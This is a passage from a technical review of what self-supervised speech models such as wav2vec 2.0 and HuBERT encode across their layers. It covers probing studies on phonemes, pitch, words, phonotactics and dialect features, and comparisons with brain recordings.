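*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) separates finding the units from predicting them. Before any training, Hsu and colleagues sorted the frames of 960 hours of audiobooks into 100 clusters, using a compact spectral summary that mostly discards pitch. A network of the same design as wav2vec 2.0 then learned to predict the cluster number of each masked frame. After 250,000 updates, the researchers clustered the vectors in its sixth layer into 500 groups and trained a new network from scratch on these labels for 400,000 updates. For their larger models, they clustered the ninth layer of the second network. The loss has the same form as the one above, except that the candidates are all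 the clusters instead of one target and 100 distractors. Hsu and colleagues argue that it matters more for the labels to be consistent than correct. They also suspected that the output of the convolutional encoder, where wav2vec 2.0 gets its targets, isn't the best place to look for units, because that encoder has limited capacity.

### Sine waves in the convolutional encoder

Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the black box of wav2vec feature encoder*, tested the convolutional encoder on artificial sounds made of one to three sine waves. For a steady tone, the encoder produced nearly the same vector at every frame. They then put an 800 Hz burst in the middle of a 200 Hz tone and shortened the burst from 320 milliseconds to 10. At 10 milliseconds, the frames that overlapped the burst could still be distinguished from the others, though less clearly.

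Choi and Yeo also ran tones from 10 to 8,000 Hz, in steps of 10 Hz, through the encoder and mapped the resulting vectors in two dimensions. The tones lay along a line in order of frequency. Adding up the distances between neighbouring tones gave a scale that was nearly even in hertz, unlike the mel scale. Sounds made of three sine waves, standing in for F0 and the first two formants, formed a grid on the map, with one formant along each axis. Varying the strengths of two tones also produced a grid. They conclude from these results that the encoder keeps everything that a spectrogram shows.

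The encoder's output differs from a spectrogram in the distances between tones. In a spectrogram, a 100 Hz tone occupies a different frequency band from both a 200 Hz tone and an 8,000 Hz tone, so by a simple comparison of the numbers it is equally far from both. In the encoder's output, it is much closer to the 200 Hz tone. Choi and Yeo see this as an advantage for the Transformer, because attention depends on how similar vectors are.

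These tests give only limited evidence that the encoder represents pitch. A single tone has energy only at its F0, so the test can't show whether the encoder represents pitch or just the frequency where the energy is. In the sounds with three components, F0 affected the vectors more than the formants did, but Choi and Yeo had also given it the largest amplitude. They didn't test an encoder with random weights, which might also put similar tones close together. A two-dimensional map of 512 dimensions can distort distances, so the cosine measurements are better evidence than the shapes on the map.

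The maps also suggest that the training language has an effect. The map for the larger wav2vec 2.0, trained on English, had an empty region around the vowel [œ], as in French "neuf", but the map for XLS-R, a model of about the same size trained on many languages, did not. Across the artificial sounds, the two English models' representations had a similarity of 0.94 to each other and 0.82 or 0.83 to XLS-R's, so the choice of recordings mattered more than the size of the network.

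### Acoustics, phones and words

Pasad and colleagues analyzed real speech at every layer of the smaller model and two larger ones, one trained on 960 hours of speech and the other on 60,000. They used audiobook sentences from LibriSpeech, which also supplied the 960 hours. For the main comparisons, they used about 150,000 frames, 39 phones and 500 words, and repeated each comparison on four samples.

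To compare a layer with a spectrogram, or with another layer, they used canonical correlation. For phones and words they used mutual information, which measures how much one label reveals about another. They averaged the frames of each phone segment into one vector and sorted the vectors into 500 clusters (5,000 for words). With $k$ for the cluster and $y$ for the phone, the score is

$$I=\sum_{k,y}p(k,y)\log\frac{p(k,y)}{p(k)\,p(y)}.$$

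The score would be 0 if the clusters had nothing to do with phones, and $\ln 39$, or about 3.7, if each cluster contained only one phone and all 39 phones were equally common. It doesn't require training a classifier, so it measures how the vectors group by themselves, which is a stricter test than whether a probe can separate them.

For word meaning, they compared each layer with GloVe, a set of vectors computed from text in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The scores peaked in these layers:

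| Property | Smaller model (12 layers) | Larger model, 60,000 hours (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | Last convolutional and first Transformer layers | Last convolutional and first Transformer layers |
| Phone identity | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | Much the same as phones | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

Pasad and colleagues call this progression from sound to meaning an acoustic-linguistic hierarchy. The evidence for the first step is strong, since the peak for the spectrogram comes well before the peak for phones in both models. The evidence for the later steps comes mostly from the larger model, because in the smaller one the peaks for phones, words and meaning lie within about two layers of each other.

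In the larger model, phone information dips around layers 13 to 17, where word information is high. Pasad and colleagues think these layers draw most on context and keep less local detail. The dip didn't appear in the model of the same size trained on only 960 hours, so it seems to come from the amount of data rather than the number of layers.

Each measurement uses only the frames of the phone or word in question, but attention can move information about a [b], for example, to other frames. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network has lost the information. A score can also rise from one layer to the next because attention has brought in information from neighbouring frames.

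There is modest evidence that wav2vec 2.0 encodes word meaning. On 11 tests that compare the similarity of word vectors with human judgements, vectors from its best layer did better than comparing the words' spellings or sounds, but worse than vectors trained specifically on word meaning. Later studies of words used more demanding tests.

### The return towards the input

Pasad and colleagues also compared every Transformer layer with the output of the convolutional encoder. The similarity fell with depth at first, then rose again in the upper layers. They liken this pattern to the behaviour of an autoencoder.

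The training task may explain this pattern. The target $q_t$ is a quantised copy of the convolutional encoder's output, so the top layer has to produce something similar. The middle layers are free to represent phones or words if this helps predict the missing audio. The upper layers then have to turn that representation back into a description of 25 milliseconds of sound, detailed enough to distinguish the target from a distractor in the same vowel. Information about phones and words decreased in these upper layers. Other researchers had seen a similar pattern in BERT, a text model that fills in hidden words.

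In most of these comparisons, at least one of the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 departs from this trend. Pasad and colleagues ran the tests on unmasked recordings. When they masked parts of the recordings and tested only those parts, the departure disappeared. The last two layers scored higher on phones and words than before, while the other layers scored lower. They leave the exact reason open, but a likely one is that the loss covers only masked frames, so training never directly constrains what the top layers produce for a visible frame. If so, the usual tests on unmasked recordings measure the top layers in a condition for which they were never trained.

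Fine-tuning on transcripts removes the training target that makes the top layers resemble the encoder's output again. In the fine-tuned models, the upper layers continued to diverge from that output, and fine-tuning changed them more than it changed the lower layers. Word information increased in layers 19 to 24 of the larger model, but phone information did not always increase. This is plausible because the fine-tuned network had to output letters, not phones.

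Pasad and colleagues reasoned that the pre-trained top layers might therefore be a poor starting point for speech recognition, so they replaced the weights of one to three of them with random numbers before fine-tuning the smaller model. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, replacing three layers lowered the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1% on the easier test set and from 56.7% to 51.8% on the harder one. With one hour, replacing a single layer lowered it only from 20.3% to 19.8%. This is the study's only result that comes from changing the network, and it shows that when transcripts were scarce, the top layers' learned weights were a worse starting point for speech recognition than random ones.

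### Is it the loss or the target?

If the training task makes wav2vec 2.0's last layers become more like the input again, models trained on other tasks should behave differently. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* extended the measurements to eleven models and two networks with random weights. Models trained with wav2vec 2.0's loss, including one trained on 53 languages, clearly showed this return toward the input. It was weaker in HuBERT and WavLM, where information about phones and words was concentrated in higher layers. The representations in the random networks changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these patterns.

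FaST-VGS fits the explanation less well. It was trained on spoken captions paired with images, without the masking loss, but it still showed the return. The 2022 paper calls the reason unclear. FaST-VGS started from eight layers of a pre-trained wav2vec 2.0, so it may have inherited the pattern.

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in their loss, the source of their targets and the number of training rounds, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. The 2022 paper suggested that the layer that supplies the targets may matter more than the form of the loss, because phonetic information peaked at a lower layer in HuBERT's first round, which used labels from a spectral summary.

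Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the effects of refinement and objective. They trained one version of HuBERT for two rounds with its own loss and another for two rounds with a contrastive loss that used 100 distractors, as in wav2vec 2.0. In each round, both versions had the same cluster labels and number of updates. Huo and Dunbar then measured the canonical correlation of each version's representations with phonemes, words and speakers.

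The models differed mainly by training round, and the loss made little difference. In both first-round models, the correlation with phonemes dropped sharply after layer 9. The correlation with words peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting level. In both second-round models, the correlation with words peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less afterward, and the correlation with phonemes did not drop sharply. By contrast, the correlation with speakers was highest in the top layers of the first-round models but dropped clearly there in the second-round models.

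A second-round model also benefits indirectly from the training that produced its labels. To check whether extra training explained the result, Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as two rounds of HuBERT training combined, but it still behaved like the first-round models.

So the loss doesn't explain why HuBERT differs, but the training target still may. First-round labels come from a spectral summary that is close to the sound, and the top layers return to something close to the sound. Second-round labels come from a middle layer that already groups speech by phonemes and words, so the top layers have much less of that grouping to undo. Huo and Dunbar make a similar argument and add that each training example contains only one speaker, so the network gains little by representing what distinguishes speakers.

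The number of clusters also rises from 100 to 500 between the first two rounds, but this can't explain all of the change, because the trend continued in a third round that also used 500 clusters, taken from layer 9 of the second model. In the top layers, the correlation with words rose further and the correlation with speakers fell further, while the correlation with phonemes hardly changed. Huo and Dunbar tested only the smaller model size and only masked training, and they note that other measurements might still reveal effects of the loss.

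Their results also don't show whether wav2vec 2.0 is at a disadvantage because its codes keep changing while the network learns to predict them, whereas HuBERT's labels stay fixed for a whole round of training. Testing this would require training versions that update their labels at intermediate rates.

### When phonemes and pitch become readable

A finished model doesn't show how much of its structure came from training. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained a wav2vec 2.0 and a two-round HuBERT from scratch, saving copies from 100 updates to 650,000. They trained a probe with one hidden layer of 256 units on every Transformer layer of each saved copy.

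The study tested five properties of English read speech. Absolute F0 is the pitch in hertz. Relative pitch, tested on speakers who were not in the probe's training data, is whether a frame lies above or below the speaker's median. The other three properties are the position of word stress, the boundaries between phones, and the identity of the phoneme out of 38. The score for absolute F0 is the share of variation explained. The other four properties have F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

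| Property | Early score | Final score, HuBERT | Final score, wav2vec 2.0 | Best final layer, HuBERT / wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute F0 | 0.82 by 10,000 updates | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 / 1 |
| Relative pitch | 0.74 at 100 updates | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7 / 5 |
| Phone boundaries | 0.65–0.68 at 100 updates | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4 / 1 |
| Word stress | 0.58–0.60 at 100 updates | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7 / 8 |
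| Phoneme identity | 0.18 at 100 updates | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9 / 8 |

After 100 updates, when a network is still nearly random, probe scores for phone boundaries and relative pitch had already reached most of their eventual maximum. These scores therefore mainly reflect the input, the architecture and the probe. Scores for phoneme identity depend mostly on training. In wav2vec 2.0, the phoneme identity score had reached 0.75 by 50,000 updates.

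The early pitch scores strengthen the doubt about Hua's WaveNet study, which had no untrained network for comparison. But the architectures and probes differ, so these scores can't be applied to WaveNet.

Tanibata and colleagues tested whether melody and rhythm become readable before speech sounds, as research on infants might suggest. That prediction failed, because phone boundaries were readable early and phoneme identity late, although both concern speech sounds. They conclude that the closer a property is to the surface of the sound, the earlier it becomes readable. Stress fits this only partly, since its readability in HuBERT was still improving well after 50,000 updates. The stress result is also the least certain, because it is based on only 600 segments from ten speakers, less than five minutes of speech.

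Absolute pitch (F0) was easy to read from the lowest layers, but its score fell to between 0.68 and 0.77 in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0. Relative pitch was about equally readable in every layer, with a slight peak in the middle. The middle layers seem to preserve whether a voice is high or low for that speaker better than its exact frequency, which would be useful for a model that has to handle many voices.

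In HuBERT, nasals such as [m] and fricatives such as [s] ended with the highest scores, 0.82 and 0.81. Stops such as [b] ended lowest at 0.71 and barely improved from the first round to the second. Tanibata and colleagues suggest that nasals and fricatives can be recognised from the sound at a single moment, while part of the evidence for a stop is in the next vowel.

The two HuBERT rounds provide another test of the target explanation. After 250,000 updates in each round, the phoneme peak was in layer 5 for the first-round model and layer 9 for the second-round model, with the same loss. The exact peak in the first round is uncertain because the best layers were almost tied, so averages over groups of layers are more reliable. From the end of the first round to the end of the second, the average phoneme score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12 and hardly changed in layers 1 to 3.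 A linear probe showed an even larger shift.

Each model was trained only once. Wav2vec 2.0 also received almost four times as much audio per update as HuBERT, so its faster progress doesn't show that its training task is more efficient.

### Measures without labels

Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *INSIDESSL*, describe layers by three measures that, unlike probes and mutual information, need no phonetic labels. The first, entropy, measures how many directions the frames of a recording spread over. If $\tilde\lambda_r$ is the share of the total variation in direction $r$, then

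$$E=-\sum_r\tilde\lambda_r\log\tilde\lambda_r ,$$

which they divide by its largest possible value. Frames that all lie along one line score 0, and frames spread evenly over all available directions score 1. The second, curvature, is the average angle between one step, from a frame to the next, and the following step. The third compares two distorted versions of a recording, with added noise, shifted pitch or missing stretches, and measures how well the vectors for the same frame still match.

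In most of the models Sadok and Alameda-Pineda tested, including HuBERT and WavLM, entropy declined slowly across the layers, from about 0.82 to 0.75. The smaller wav2vec 2.0 started the same way, but its entropy fell sharply at layer 11, to nearly that of a plain spectrogram. In its last two layers, the loss that measures the mismatch between distorted versions also rose, from about 1.0 to 3.0. The researchers mention the quantised targets as a possible cause but can't rule out others, such as the way the training happened to proceed.

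The same break appears in a more direct test. For each layer, a decoder was trained to turn that layer's vectors back into a spectrogram, then given the vectors of every other layer. If the decoder still works on another layer's vectors, the two layers represent speech in a similar form. Judged by how much of the speech content was preserved, decoders transferred well among layers 1 to 10 of wav2vec 2.0, but there was a sharp break at layer 11. Decoders trained on deep layers also worked better on earlier layers than decoders trained on early layers did on deeper ones.

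These results match the odd behavior of the last two layers in the 2021 analysis. Tanibata and colleagues saw a similar pattern with probes, as phoneme scores in their wav2vec 2.0 fell from 0.83 in layer 8 to 0.72 and 0.69 in the last two layers. Three teams have therefore found the anomaly with different methods. But Sadok and Alameda-Pineda don't report measurements on frames hidden by the training mask, where Pasad and colleagues saw the anomaly disappear. Repeating the entropy measurement on masked frames would show whether the top layers still compress speech that much, or do so only when no frames are masked.

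The studies also disagree about pitch in the top layers. Tanibata and colleagues found that scores for absolute F0 were lowest in the middle layers and rose again towards the top, which fits a return towards the input. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda used a linear probe and found that pitch faded towards the final layers of wav2vec 2.0. The top layers may contain pitch in a form that a probe with a hidden layer can extract but a linear probe can't, though the two teams also used different trained models and different speech.

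Labels are still needed to work out what label-free measures mean for speech. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda trained linear probes for phonemes, pitch and speaker identity, and correlated the probes' scores with the three measures across layers. Where entropy was higher, pitch and speaker scores were higher (correlations of 0.77 and 0.84), while phoneme scores tended to be lower (−0.46). They interpret the negative correlation as a sign that compression helps to tell phonemes apart. However, many things change with depth, so two quantities can correlate across layers without one affecting the other. The collapse in wav2vec 2.0 is also a counterexample to a simple rule that more compression is better for phonemes, because the model's most compressed layers are among its worst for them.

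## Words, sound rules and comparison with human listeners

The 2021 layer analysis found information about words as well as phones in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0. The two are hard to separate, because a word's phonemes usually identify it. A probe that recognises "cat" may only be detecting [k], [æ] and [t]. Findings about grammar and meaning have the same weakness. A probe that can identify "cat" from its sounds can also learn that it is a noun and an animal, even if the network represents "cat" as no more similar to "dog" than to "cap".

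### Subtracting the phonemes

Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, subtracted phoneme information from the representations before they probed for words. They used the smaller HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models, without fine-tuning, and LibriSpeech recordings in which every frame has a phoneme label and a word label. For each layer, they rescaled every unit to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, fitted a regression that predicts a frame's vector from its phoneme label, and subtracted the prediction:

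$$r_t = x_t - W y_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the rescaled vector for frame $t$, and $y_t$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the frame's phoneme. Since only one entry is 1, the prediction $W y_t$ is close to the average vector for that phoneme. Subtracting it from $x_t$ leaves the residual, $r_t$, so the method is called residualisation. For a frame in the vowel of "cat", the subtraction removes what the frame shares with [æ] frames in general.

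Huo and Dunbar then repeated the procedure with labels for pairs of phonemes (the current one plus the previous or the next) and for triples (the current one plus both neighbours). A triple can make up a whole short word, as [k]-[æ]-[t] does in "cat", so subtracting its average could remove the word along with its sounds. They therefore fitted the regression without the frames where the triple was the whole word. The average for [k]-[æ]-[t] comes instead from longer words, such as "catalogue".

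Finally, a linear probe classified each frame by which of 8,217 words it belonged to. Its input was a single frame's vector, so it could succeed only if that vector contained information about sounds elsewhere in the word. The probe mostly failed on the last convolutional layer, where a frame covers 25 milliseconds. Accuracy rose steeply in the Transformer and peaked at just over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0.

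Subtracting single phonemes left this pattern intact, and subtracting pairs lowered accuracy slightly more in the early layers. Subtracting triples lowered accuracy a lot in most layers, but word identity could still be decoded in the same peak layers. Even there, accuracy on words of three to six phonemes fell sharply, though it stayed well above 50.3%, the score for always guessing the most common word for each triple.

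The subtraction did not remove all the phoneme information. In layer 8 of wav2vec 2.0, the accuracy of a linear probe for phonemes fell from 84% to 27%, which is still above the 11.6% expected from always guessing the most common phoneme. Huo and Dunbar attribute most of the remaining accuracy to the frames they had excluded, because including those frames brought it below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models. They also point out that the remaining phoneme accuracy hardly varies across the middle layers, while word accuracy varies considerably, so the two probes probably rely on different information. The subtraction was much less effective in the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, where phoneme accuracy remained at 60% and 51%. Those layers had already behaved oddly in several other tests.

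Huo and Dunbar conclude that the networks treat words as units to some extent, although the training task does not obviously require it. A phoneme lasts about 65 milliseconds on average, so one masked span of 200 milliseconds covers only about three phonemes, and each target describes a single frame. A network could do fairly well with local context alone. Huo and Dunbar don't claim to know what the networks encode about a word beyond its identity.

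A less interesting explanation is that the probe is using information about more distant sounds. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, propose that a single frame's vector is a sum of separate vectors for the previous, current and next phone. Subtracting triples should remove roughly those three vectors. If the frame's vector also contains the phone two places back, the probe could still identify a longer word from its phones. Huo and Dunbar stopped at triples because regressions on longer sequences would be unreliable, and they acknowledge that the networks may gather enough context to identify a word without building a separate representation of it.

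Another weakness of the evaluation is that the probe may have been tested on utterances it was trained on. Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, but they don't say whether all the frames of one spoken word stayed in the same fold. The test material is a small part of LibriSpeech, so many of the 8,217 words probably occur only once or twice. If neighbouring frames of one "catalogue" were in both the training and the test data, the probe could succeed by recognising that utterance. Testing the probe only on recordings left out of its training data would rule this out.

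A second experiment avoids the word probe. Using layer 9 of HuBERT, Huo and Dunbar cut speech into stretches at points where successive frames differ most and clustered the stretches. They then measured how much the phoneme sequences within a cluster differed. Subtracting single phonemes reduced this difference from 0.508 to 0.463 (0 would mean identical sequences), so it made words easier to discover. Subtracting triples increased it to 0.556. Huo and Dunbar suggest that short sequences of phonemes help to locate word boundaries, since some sequences are common inside words and others occur mostly where one word ends and the next begins.

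### More sound than meaning

In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023), Pasad, Chien and colleagues compared ten models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, on several properties of words. They averaged the frames of each spoken word and measured the canonical correlation between these averages and descriptions of the words' pronunciation, grammar and meaning. In the smaller wav2vec 2.0, the correlations were highest in layers 5 to 7. In all ten models, the correlation with pronunciation peaked in lower layers than the correlations with grammar and meaning.

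The descriptions of grammar and meaning are the same for a word in every sentence. The grammatical description of "light", for example, is always 52% noun, 41% adjective and a little of two other categories. A layer that only identifies words could therefore also correlate with these descriptions. Huo and Dunbar make this objection to both the 2021 and the 2023 analyses.

A test on whole sentences is harder to explain in this way. Pasad and colleagues averaged the vectors for all the frames of each spoken sentence, then checked whether sentences that people rated as similar in meaning also had similar vectors. The data contained 638 sentence pairs, each read by four speakers. The number of words shared by the two transcripts had a correlation of 0.4 with the human ratings, and the best layers scored at least 50% higher. The highest-scoring speech network, VG-HuBERT, which also learned from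 images paired with spoken captions, reached 0.64. A text model scored 0.77. The networks' advantage over word counting suggests some sensitivity to meaning, but it could also come partly from pairs such as "run" and "running", which are similar in both sound and meaning but don't count as shared words.

Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, compared similarity in sound with similarity in meaning, using pairs of near-homophones, such as "mind" and "mound", and pairs of synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Two words counted as near-homophones if changing one into the other took edits to no more than 40% of the phonemes in the longer word. For their main tests, they played each word to the network without the rest of its sentence and measured the cosine similarity between each pair's averaged vectors.

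Choi and colleagues compared the vectors for pairs of words in six models, including the smaller and larger versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In every layer of all six, near-homophones had more similar vectors than synonyms did. Synonyms were usually more similar than random pairs, so the vectors contained some trace of meaning. The ordering also held when they paired English words with words from other languages.

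Cosine similarity can hide information, though. Suppose that meaning accounts for 5% of a vector's squared length and sound for the other 95%, in separate dimensions. Two exact synonyms with unrelated sounds then have a similarity of 0.05. If two near-homophones have unrelated meanings and a similarity of 0.7 in the sound dimensions, their overall similarity is 0.67. A probe that used only the meaning dimensions would still recognise the synonyms perfectly. Huo and Dunbar raise this problem, and Choi and colleagues themselves say that information can exist in a representation without determining its distances. So the result shows that sound dominates the distances between vectors, but it doesn't show that meaning is hard to extract.

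In these analyses, most of wav2vec 2.0's word information is in the middle layers, and the evidence of meaning is weaker than the evidence of sound. The results differ on whether sound and meaning peak in different layers. Pasad and colleagues found that pronunciation peaked in lower layers than meaning, while Choi and colleagues found that the same layers were best for near-homophones and synonyms. The measures are too different to settle the question, because canonical correlation picks out the most useful directions and cosine similarity uses all of them.

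High scores on practical tasks don't prove that a speech model captures more than which words were spoken. On Fluent Speech Commands, where the task is to identify what a speaker wants (to change the language, say), classifiers built on frozen speech models reach over 99% accuracy. But Choi and colleagues reached 100% with a simple decision tree that was given only the number of times each word occurred, so recognising the words is enough to do well on this test.

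### Which consonants English allows

English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but hardly ever "sr". Rules about which sound sequences a language permits are called phonotactics, and they affect what people hear. In an experiment by Massaro and Cohen, listeners heard a sound halfway between [l] and [r] more often as [r] after [t], and more often as [l] after [s].

In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) tried the same experiment on wav2vec 2.0. From synthetic recordings of the made-up syllables "lih" and "rih", they generated an eleven-step continuum from a clear [l] (step 0) to a clear [r] (step 10). They built similar continua with [t], [s] or [v] in front, each in a male and a female voice. For each voice, every continuum came from the same two syllables, so the ambiguous consonant was nearly the same in each context.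 Using made-up syllables kept the network from relying on familiar words.

For models fine-tuned to write letters, they compared the probabilities of "L" and "R". For models without fine-tuning, they measured whether a layer's vector for the ambiguous sound $X$ was closer to its vector for the clear [l] or for the clear [r]:

$$\mathrm{sim}(X,R)=1-\frac{D(X,R)}{D(X,R)+D(X,L)},$$

where $D$ is the cosine distance. A score of 0.5 means that $X$ is equally far from both. If its distance is 0.1 to [r] and 0.3 to [l], the score is 0.75.

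In the fine-tuned model, "R" overtook "L" at step 4 after [t] but only at step 6 after [s], the same bias that listeners show. The difference between the two contexts first became noticeable around the fourth Transformer layer and was largest for the most ambiguous sounds. The model trained only on untranscribed speech showed a smaller difference, starting around layer 4 or 5, so fine-tuning strengthened the bias but wasn't necessary for it. A network with random weights and one trained on non-speech sounds showed no such difference.

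The two control networks rule out some simple explanations, such as a side effect of the architecture. But they don't show that the speech-trained network learned a rule about English, because a preceding consonant can also change how the next one sounds. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) notes that infants and even nonhuman animals show similar context effects, which has led to a debate about how much low-level processing explains. A network might learn from any language that [l] and [r] sound slightly different after [t] than after [s]. Testing a network trained on a language that allows "tl" and "sr" would help separate this acoustic effect from phonotactics.

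De Heer Kloots and Zuidema call their experiments exploratory because they covered one pair of consonants in a few contexts. The 2026 work on tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words, concludes that a network may still need training with labels to take account of at least some kinds of phonological context.

### Dropped consonants in African American English

Many varieties of English have a sound rule that drops the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes". The rule is widespread in African American English, where it contributes to speech recognition errors. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) asked whether a network's representation of the shortened form still contains information about the missing consonant.

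The 6,760 examples came from interviews recorded in Washington, DC and Detroit. About half were full pronunciations, with the final consonant, and half were reduced, without it. The probes had one hidden layer of 200 units, and no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. In both wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, probes distinguished full from reduced pronunciations with typically 70% to 80% accuracy, compared with 46% to 53% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

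A second test used only words that end in /nt/ or /nd/. With the last consonant dropped, both types end in [n]. The probe learned to tell the two types apart using the [n] of reduced words, and then had to classify words pronounced in full. Its accuracy peaked at about 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper, both around layer 9. Mojarad and Tang conclude that both networks represent the reduced form as a systematic variant of the full one, rather than as a word with a sound missing.

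The probe might instead be identifying the word. Mojarad and Tang limited each word to 100 examples but don't describe keeping the test words out of the training data. If "want" occurs in both the training and test data, the probe can learn that frames from "want" belong with /nt/ without any information about a missing [t]. This is a serious possibility because Huo and Dunbar could read word identity from single frames in nearby layers. The probe may also be relying on the sound itself, because English vowels and nasals tend to be shorter before [t] than before [d], even if the speaker barely pronounces the final consonant. Testing the probe on new words would separate word identity from the other explanations, and comparing its score with that of a probe on the spectrogram would show how well the sound alone predicts the answer.

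The lower score on the first test could have more than one cause too. Mojarad and Tang attribute it to reduction being a matter of degree, which is plausible for natural speech. But a program labeled which pronunciations were reduced, and its mistakes would also lower the probe's score.

The close results for wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper suggest that a model can retain this information without being trained on transcripts. Recognisers still make more errors on African American English, with word error rates up to twice as high in some research that Mojarad and Tang cite. Having the information in the encoder evidently doesn't guarantee a correct transcript.

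### Comparing layers with brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity in each of thousands of small volumes called voxels. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) compared wav2vec 2.0 with fMRI recordings of 412 people who listened to about an hour of audiobooks in their own language. Of these people, 351 spoke English and the rest spoke French or Mandarin.

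Instead of using the published network, Millet and colleagues trained new ones on 600 hours of speech each, an amount they consider roughly comparable to what infants hear while they acquire language. They played the audiobooks to a network, smoothed and delayed its activations to imitate the slow blood response, and fitted a linear regression from the activations to each voxel. The brain score is the correlation between prediction and measurement on held-out recordings,

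$$R=\operatorname{corr}(Y,\;WX),$$

where $X$ is the activations, $Y$ the measured response and $W$ the fitted weights.

The trained networks predicted activity in nearly all areas of the cortex, most accurately in the auditory cortex. Early Transformer layers matched the primary and secondary auditory areas, while deeper layers matched areas associated with later stages of speech processing. Networks trained to predict phoneme labels for the same 600 hours did slightly worse, by 0.002.

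The type of sound used for training had a small but consistent effect on the score. On average, networks trained on non-speech sounds scored 0.006 higher than networks with random weights, those trained on a foreign language scored another 0.002 higher, and those trained on the listener's own language 0.002 higher again. In two speech-related areas of the temporal lobe, the network with random weights reached 67% of the native-language network's score, and the one trained on non-speech sounds reached 87%. Most of the match in these areas therefore doesn't depend on learning about speech.

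Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, found a similar order of layers using other brain recordings, from six people who each heard more than five hours of stories. Layer 9 of HuBERT predicted brain responses best overall, and is one of the two HuBERT layers from which Huo and Dunbar found words easiest to decode. Once that layer was in the regression, detailed acoustic features and descriptions of how speakers articulate each phoneme explained nothing further. The best layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also predicted the responses better than a recogniser trained on the same amount of transcribed speech.

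The main challenge concerns language areas at later stages of processing. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, used brain recordings from six people who both heard and read the same stories. They used residualisation to strip each network's representations of simple properties, such as the spectrogram, the number of phonemes and their phonological features, and then recomputed the match with the brain.

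The match in the late language areas fell to chance for wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, but text models such as BERT kept most of theirs. In the early auditory areas, the speech models kept a significant match that none of the simple properties explained. Oota and colleagues conclude that the earlier matches between speech models and the brain are largely due to low-level information.

The "low-level" features include 858 possible pairs of phonemes, which identify some short words. Subtracting those pairs lowered even BERT's match by 20% to 40% in the late language areas, so the method may remove some information about words along with the sounds. But BERT kept much of its match, so this doesn't easily explain why the speech models lost all of theirs.

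These results are compatible with Huo and Dunbar's. A vector can identify a word without being close to the vectors of words with similar meanings, and Oota and colleagues compared brain responses over two-second intervals, not single frames. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) starts from the premise that speech models lack this kind of meaning. It trains three of them further on fMRI recordings to try to add it, and reports that their semantic understanding improved.

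### Why a linear match doesn't show a shared mechanism

A high brain score means that a weighted sum of the network's activations follows the brain's response. It doesn't require the two to compute anything in the same way. Let $s_t$ be a list of properties of the sound at time $t$, such as its loudness and the number of phonemes. Suppose the network's activations are $x_t=As_t$ and a voxel's response is $y_t=b\cdot s_t$. The regression can then predict the voxel perfectly if some weights $w$ satisfy

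$$w^\top A=b^\top .$$

The brain score depends only on whether the activations preserve the properties that the voxel's response varies with, not on the steps that produced $A$ and $b$. A loudness meter would therefore get a good brain score in any voxel whose response varies with loudness.

Oota and colleagues found that when people read the stories silently, the speech models' representations of the spoken version predicted activity in early visual areas better than in late language areas. This doesn't imply that wav2vec 2.0 works like the early visual areas, which process the shapes on a page. They attribute the match to properties that the written and spoken stories share, since a stretch with more letters usually has more phonemes, but in their detailed results these properties explained only part of it.

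The fMRI recordings are also slow, with one measurement every two seconds. wav2vec 2.0 produces about 100 vectors in that time, and a 300-millisecond "ba" is over long before the next measurement. Different ways of processing the change from [b] to the vowel could therefore produce the same signal. Some of the model's steps are known to differ from a listener's, since a Transformer layer can also use later sound, whereas a listener hears a story in order.

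The match between the order of layers and the order of brain areas is more informative than a single high score, because it suggests that training produces a progression from acoustic to more abstract information similar to the brain's. However, two systems can produce the same sequence of intermediate results in different ways.

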